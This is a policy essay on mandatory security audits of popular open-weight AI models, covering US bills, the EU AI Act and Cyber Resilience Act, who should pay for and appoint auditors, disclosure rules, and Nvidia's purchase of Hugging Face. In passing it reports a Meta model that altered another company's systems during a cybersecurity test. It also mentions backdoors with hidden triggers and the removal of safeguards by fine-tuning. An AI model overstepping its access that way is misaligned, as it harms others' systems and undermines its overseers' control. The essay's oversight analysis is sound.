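No law or published bill in the United States or the European Union seems to require security audits of open models based on how many people have downloaded them. Legislators have proposed many compulsory AI audits since 2024, but almost all would apply to companies that build the most expensive or capable models. The auditors would mostly examine dangerous capabilities and safety procedures, not the files users download.

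### The nearest proposals

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a safety review for highly capable AI models but apparently left out open-weight ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the review should include them. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks lobbying by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association was partly responsible for the exclusion. The review is officially voluntary, but both MacCarthy and the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, call it voluntary in name only.

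MacCarthy mainly argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model any safer. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less rigorously. He wants Congress to make the review permanent and mandatory. The government would ban models that fail and enforce the ban through hosts such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that run models for customers.

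MacCarthy proposes evaluating models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, regardless of how often they are downloaded, rather than auditing their security. But enforcement through hosts would work for security audits too, and the usual objections to it are weaker there. Critics of a ban say that bad actors can strip the safeguards from open weights in minutes, or download a banned model abroad. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or avoid them by training another model on its answers. This is only partly convincing, because a company running a closed model can watch for such attempts and block the account. A security audit, however, protects the person who downloads the model, so that person has no reason to evade it.

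*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills in Congress on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who would do the testing. The table also includes two state measures.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Who examines it |
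|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Very expensive models and their derivatives | An auditor that the developer hires every year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above thresholds for computing, revenue and spending | Licensed "independent verification organisations" |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | Independent verification organisations |
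| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models, before release or internal use | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

SB 1047 was the earliest of these. According to the California Legislature's summary, auditors would have checked developers' compliance every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed the bill.

None of these measures would cover all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the most-downloaded model on Hugging Face, because it is far too small and cheap. The FRONTIER Act's regulator could raise the bill's thresholds, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), but that would only shorten the list of companies covered. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal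 oversight into frontier AI*, also selects models by the computing power used to train them.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets another threshold that most open models would not meet. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing directly from it. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* says coverage will also depend on how developers release the weights.

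A US state could write its own audit rule for popular models, but Congress might override it. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new third-party audit duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that a revision outlined in November would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate Senate draft from September would override state AI laws.

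In September, the heads of six large companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external safety auditors. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require external audits of every frontier developer, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Such a law would still not cover the anonymous uploaders and small developers responsible for much of what people download.

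### What existing law covers

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) comes closest to counting users. It requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 excuses developers of free and open-source models from the first two duties if the weights and certain other information are public.

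The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate models below that level. One criterion for designation, in Annex XIII, is a model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This is the closest either jurisdiction comes to a download threshold, but it would be hard to apply because companies that download an open model don't usually register with its developer.

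Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers, but not to hire an outside auditor. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model in some circumstances. Both articles apply to general-purpose models, so they would not cover the most-downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose only if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is an embedding model that generates none of these.

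*Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, warns that the Act could subject closed models to rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open models to very little. This is less of a danger for models above the systemic-risk threshold, because the open-source exemption doesn't apply to them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) is more useful for the software around a model. Most of its duties start in December 2027 and apply to manufacturers, including companies that sell software. A manufacturer that puts an open-source component in its product must take reasonable care that the component doesn't make the product insecure.

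The Act has lighter rules for "stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Under Article 24, a steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, and in some cases must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Regulators cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules. Article 25 lets the Commission create voluntary programmes in which developers, users or others can have open-source software assessed against the Act's requirements.

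Such a programme could suit Transformers or vLLM well. It is less clear whether a file of weights counts as software under the Act, which defines software as computer code. According to the Act's introductory text, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself put it on the market, so a host would not have a seller's duties just because it stores the files.

American state laws mostly cover large developers. According to *United States*, Tam's summary of frontier AI rules, California has required these developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's audits will cover compliance, so an auditor could complete one by examining a company's procedures without opening a model file.

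As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. A register would help any audit scheme, but it wouldn't require anyone to commission an audit.

### Four possible duty-holders

A new law could put the duty to commission an audit on the developer, the host, a company that uses the model, or a public body that buys a service based on it.

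| Duty-holder | Legal hook | Sanction | Anonymous uploader | Foreign developer | Abandoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Releasing a model to people in the country | Fine or ban on release | The regulator has nobody to fine | The regulator needs a local representative or office | There may be nobody left to act |
| Host | Offering the download | Fine, or order to label or remove the files | The host can act without knowing who the uploader is | The host can act if it operates in the country | The host can commission an audit or stop offering the model |
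| Company using the model | Rules for its industry | Fine or order to stop using the model | The company arranges an audit or picks another model | The same | The company also has to maintain its own copy |
| Public purchaser | Terms of the contract | Loss of the contract | The supplier arranges an audit or picks another model | The same | The purchaser can pay for the audit itself |

The developer is the best choice if it is an established company. It has the training records, can fix what the auditor finds, and can arrange the audit before release, when it is most useful. But a fine does little to deter a developer with no business in the country requiring the audit. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the American market, which might persuade a company that also sells cloud services there but not one that only gives away files.

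Hugging Face told NTIA in 2024 that uncertainty about each contributor's liability can discourage international research. When volunteers in several countries build a model, the duty to commission an audit should therefore fall only on the organisation that publishes it. The publisher cannot simply pass this duty to users through a licence, because licences are hard to enforce once the weights are public. CFG cites Meta's models, which people allegedly used for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

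The host is easier to reach than the developer and can act even when the developer is unknown. Hugging Face says a platform can add warnings, steer users to safer models, restrict access or remove files. It contrasts this with torrents, which xAI used to release its Grok model and in which users pass files directly to one another. Nobody can add a warning to those copies, and users have to trust whoever shares the file.

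Hosts do not always use these powers consistently. Hugging Face removed the version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking, but kept other models that uploaders had advertised in similar terms. It did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. If the law gives hosts a duty, it should also set written criteria and let uploaders appeal. It should probably not make the host pay for every audit, since deleting the model would cost less.

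A company that uses a model knows the exact version, the software that runs it and the tools the model can control. A hospital, for example, can therefore commission a much more relevant audit than the developer can. But a hundred hospitals might each pay for the same audit of the same files. The law should let them rely on a published report if the file hashes match, and pay only to have their own settings checked. A duty on companies that use models would do little for hobbyists, except that they could read the published reports.

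Tam advises companies to check their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A company that downloads an open model often has only a licence that disclaims responsibility, so it cannot count on the developer to report problems.

Public purchasers can require audits in their contracts and may need no new law to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to pass federal security reviews to remain eligible for government contracts, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. Those reviews would cover whether models help with cyberattacks and weapons, but a contract could require an audit of a model's files and code in the same way. The duty would have to fall on the supplier, because the developer of a free model may have no government contract. Agencies would also need to know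 which open models they use. Hugging Face suggested a federal inventory of them in 2024.

The law should probably divide the duty, because no single party is the right choice for every model. Hosts would run automatic checks on every upload. Companies that release popular or eagerly awaited models would commission audits of them, and operators of critical services would do the same for the versions they use. Audits of popular models whose developers are unknown, gone or unable to pay would need public money.

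### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. A licence, as in the FRONTIER Act, or a register like California's can exclude incompetent or dishonest firms, but the remaining firms will still want to be hired again. The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by using government evaluators, who would be independent of the developer but perhaps not of a government that wanted its own country's models to outcompete foreign ones.

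It would be better if the regulator kept a list of qualified firms and assigned one to each model. The developer could object if the firm had a conflict of interest, such as working for a competitor, but could not pick a replacement. The auditor should not have helped build the model or the tools under review. For example, a firm that sells a malware scanner should not decide whether a clean result from that scanner is good enough.

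A levy on companies that profit from open models, including hosts and cloud providers, could fund the audits. Splitting the roughly $9.9 million a year estimated earlier equally among the 50 largest publishers would cost each about $200,000, which Alibaba could easily pay but a volunteer group could not. A levy based on revenue would be fairer, and auditors would not have to rely on one developer's goodwill to be paid.

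### Who is liable

An auditor's liability should match what the auditor can know. No test can rule out backdoors, so careful firms would refuse to test weights if they had to pay for every backdoor they missed. With no liability, though, a firm could skip the difficult work and still sign the report. Auditors should be liable for reporting tests they didn't run, hiding a conflict of interest, or carelessly missing something visible in the files, such as a script that downloads malware, but not for missing a backdoor that their stated method was unlikely to find.

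The developer should remain responsible for its own model even if the audit was clean. Otherwise developers could use audits to shield themselves from liability. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. For open models, a law like this would have to settle whether the original developer is also liable for a copy that a stranger has retrained. It would be unfair to blame the developer for something the stranger added, but it could be fair to blame it for a flaw that was already in the original.

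### What to publish and when

The rules on publication have to protect users without giving attackers a head start. They could work like this:

1. When the audit starts, the regulator publishes the model's name, the exact version, the auditor and the scope. The developer then can't quietly abandon an audit that is going badly.
2. If the auditor finds a hostile file, it tells the host the same day. The host stops the downloads and warns users. Nobody needs to wait for a malicious uploader to prepare a fix.
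3. If the auditor finds an ordinary flaw, the people who can fix it get a private report and perhaps 90 days. The regulator can extend this, but has to announce that it has done so.
4. At the deadline, the auditor publishes its findings, the hashes of the files, what it did not test and the developer's reply.
5. If the auditor finds a working backdoor, it describes the behaviour at once but does not publish the trigger. People will go on using old copies, and anyone who knew the trigger could attack them. Companies that run the model should receive the trigger privately so that they can block it.

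### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, and popular open models increase demand for those chips. It also publishes its own models, such as Nemotron. If Hugging Face chose the auditors or decided which models passed, Nvidia would gain from lenient audits of popular models in general and from strict audits of Nemotron's rivals.

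In July, Nvidia also organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days later, but Anthropic did not. Users and competitors could reasonably doubt an audit result that Nvidia controlled, although none of this shows that Nvidia would interfere with an audit.

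Hugging Face had a conflict of interest even before the sale, because it wrote Transformers and safetensors, two of the libraries that most need auditing. In its comments to NTIA, it supported access for outside organisations without conflicts of interest, and warned that developers' own tests can unintentionally understate a model's harms.

A regulator could manage the conflict without keeping Hugging Face out of the scheme. The company could run automatic checks, but an outside body would write the rules and test them with sample files. Hugging Face would publish a log of every removal and the reason for it. The regulator would assign auditors to Nvidia's models and Hugging Face's libraries, as it does for everyone else. It should also measure how long each developer's flagged files stay online, to see whether Nvidia gets better treatment.

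Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes a more drastic framework, under which a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework is not yet a bill and does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear whether Nvidia would have to sell Hugging Face, stop making models, or do neither. Separation would remove much of the conflict but would take years, while rules on who appoints the auditor could start much sooner.

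### Objections to compulsion

Volunteers are the most likely to suffer from a badly written rule. The federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the FRONTIER Act also has a revenue threshold. Unless a rule based on downloads included a similar exemption, a student whose small model became popular could suddenly have legal duties. The law should exempt people who earn nothing from their models and pay for the audit if the model matters. Volunteers should be free to ignore the auditor, in which case the host would label the model accordingly.

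Even a free audit would leave some burden, because somebody has to read the reports, and some volunteers would rather delete a model than deal with them. Money for repairs would help, but a few useful models would probably still disappear.

Opponents also expect models and users to move to other sites. MacCarthy thinks a ban would push dangerous models into places that ordinary companies avoid. He may be right about companies, but hobbyists already use torrents and small hosts. If Hugging Face had to remove a harmless model because nobody had paid for an audit, some users would get it from a site with no malware scanning and be worse off. A host should therefore remove models because of bad audit findings, but not because they lack an audit. Mirrors are a smaller problem for models that pass, because users can check any copy's hashes against the audit report.

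An official audit could also make people careless, as the "safe mode" label seems to have done. A precise report with an expiry date would help those who read it, but most users would see only a badge. The badge could at least list what the auditor examined, such as "code and files checked, weights not tested". I expect some users would still be falsely reassured whatever the wording, which is a real drawback of the scheme.

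Mandatory audits might benefit large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more revenue. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says many safety concerns are sincere but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also face cheaper open-weight rivals. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that those rivals are only a little over four months behind the leading closed American models. The objection that regulation favours large companies is stronger against an audit of popular open models than against the frontier bills, which exempt small companies and cover closed models too. Public funding would remove most of the direct cost. Closed models should face comparable checks on their own code and libraries, because otherwise the law would favour companies that keep their models closed.

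Because so many popular models are Chinese, it is hard to avoid the suspicion that an audit requirement is biased against them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says independent tests have found Chinese models much easier to manipulate than American ones, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others. If so, auditors should test every model for these weaknesses and publish all the results. Where possible, the people who judge the output should not know which model produced it. Regulators could also accept reports from qualified foreign auditors. A government could still keep out foreign models by delaying their audits, so the law should set a time limit for audits and let models stay available while their developers wait.

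### The case for voluntary and publicly funded audits

Anyone who can download an open-weight model can examine its files, code and weights. So a government could hire auditors and publish their findings without identifying the developer, proving jurisdiction or defining who counts as a "provider". It could do this as easily for an anonymous or abandoned model as for one from Google. This is a big advantage over closed models, which outsiders usually need the developer's permission to examine.

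Voluntary audits also tend to get better cooperation. CNCF persuaded many projects to accept audits by offering them a higher status and paying for the audits. The Manhattan Institute proposes a larger incentive for AI companies, which would receive protection from antitrust law to cooperate on security if they released capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The proposal mainly concerns American frontier companies and would do little for small, old models, but it shows that governments can use incentives as well as fines.

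Public money could also go directly to shared software. A House bill would have the US cybersecurity agency CISA give grants to developers of critical open-source packages for security evaluations, patches and maintenance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies would also have to give those developers access to advanced models that find and fix flaws. The grants would pay for finding flaws and also for repairing them, which most audit proposals neglect. But they are for developers based in the United States, even though a flaw in a European maintainer's library can harm American users just as much.

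If audits are voluntary, the developers who most need one may be the least willing to have it. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* makes this argument about frontier companies and calls for mandatory tests, independent audits and regulators who can remove dangerous systems. Publicly funded audits can end when their budget does, as happened with the EU's FOSSA programme.

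Legal requirements are most useful where public auditors need a company's cooperation. Auditors can read published code without the company's help, but they can't make it hand over training records, repair a flaw or contribute to the cost. A government could start by paying for audits of popular models and shared libraries, and by requiring hosts to act on malicious files. It could then add legal duties for commercial developers that refused to provide records or fix serious flaws. This approach would place no new duties on volunteer developers, and the government could check whether the audits were finding anything before making the law stricter.
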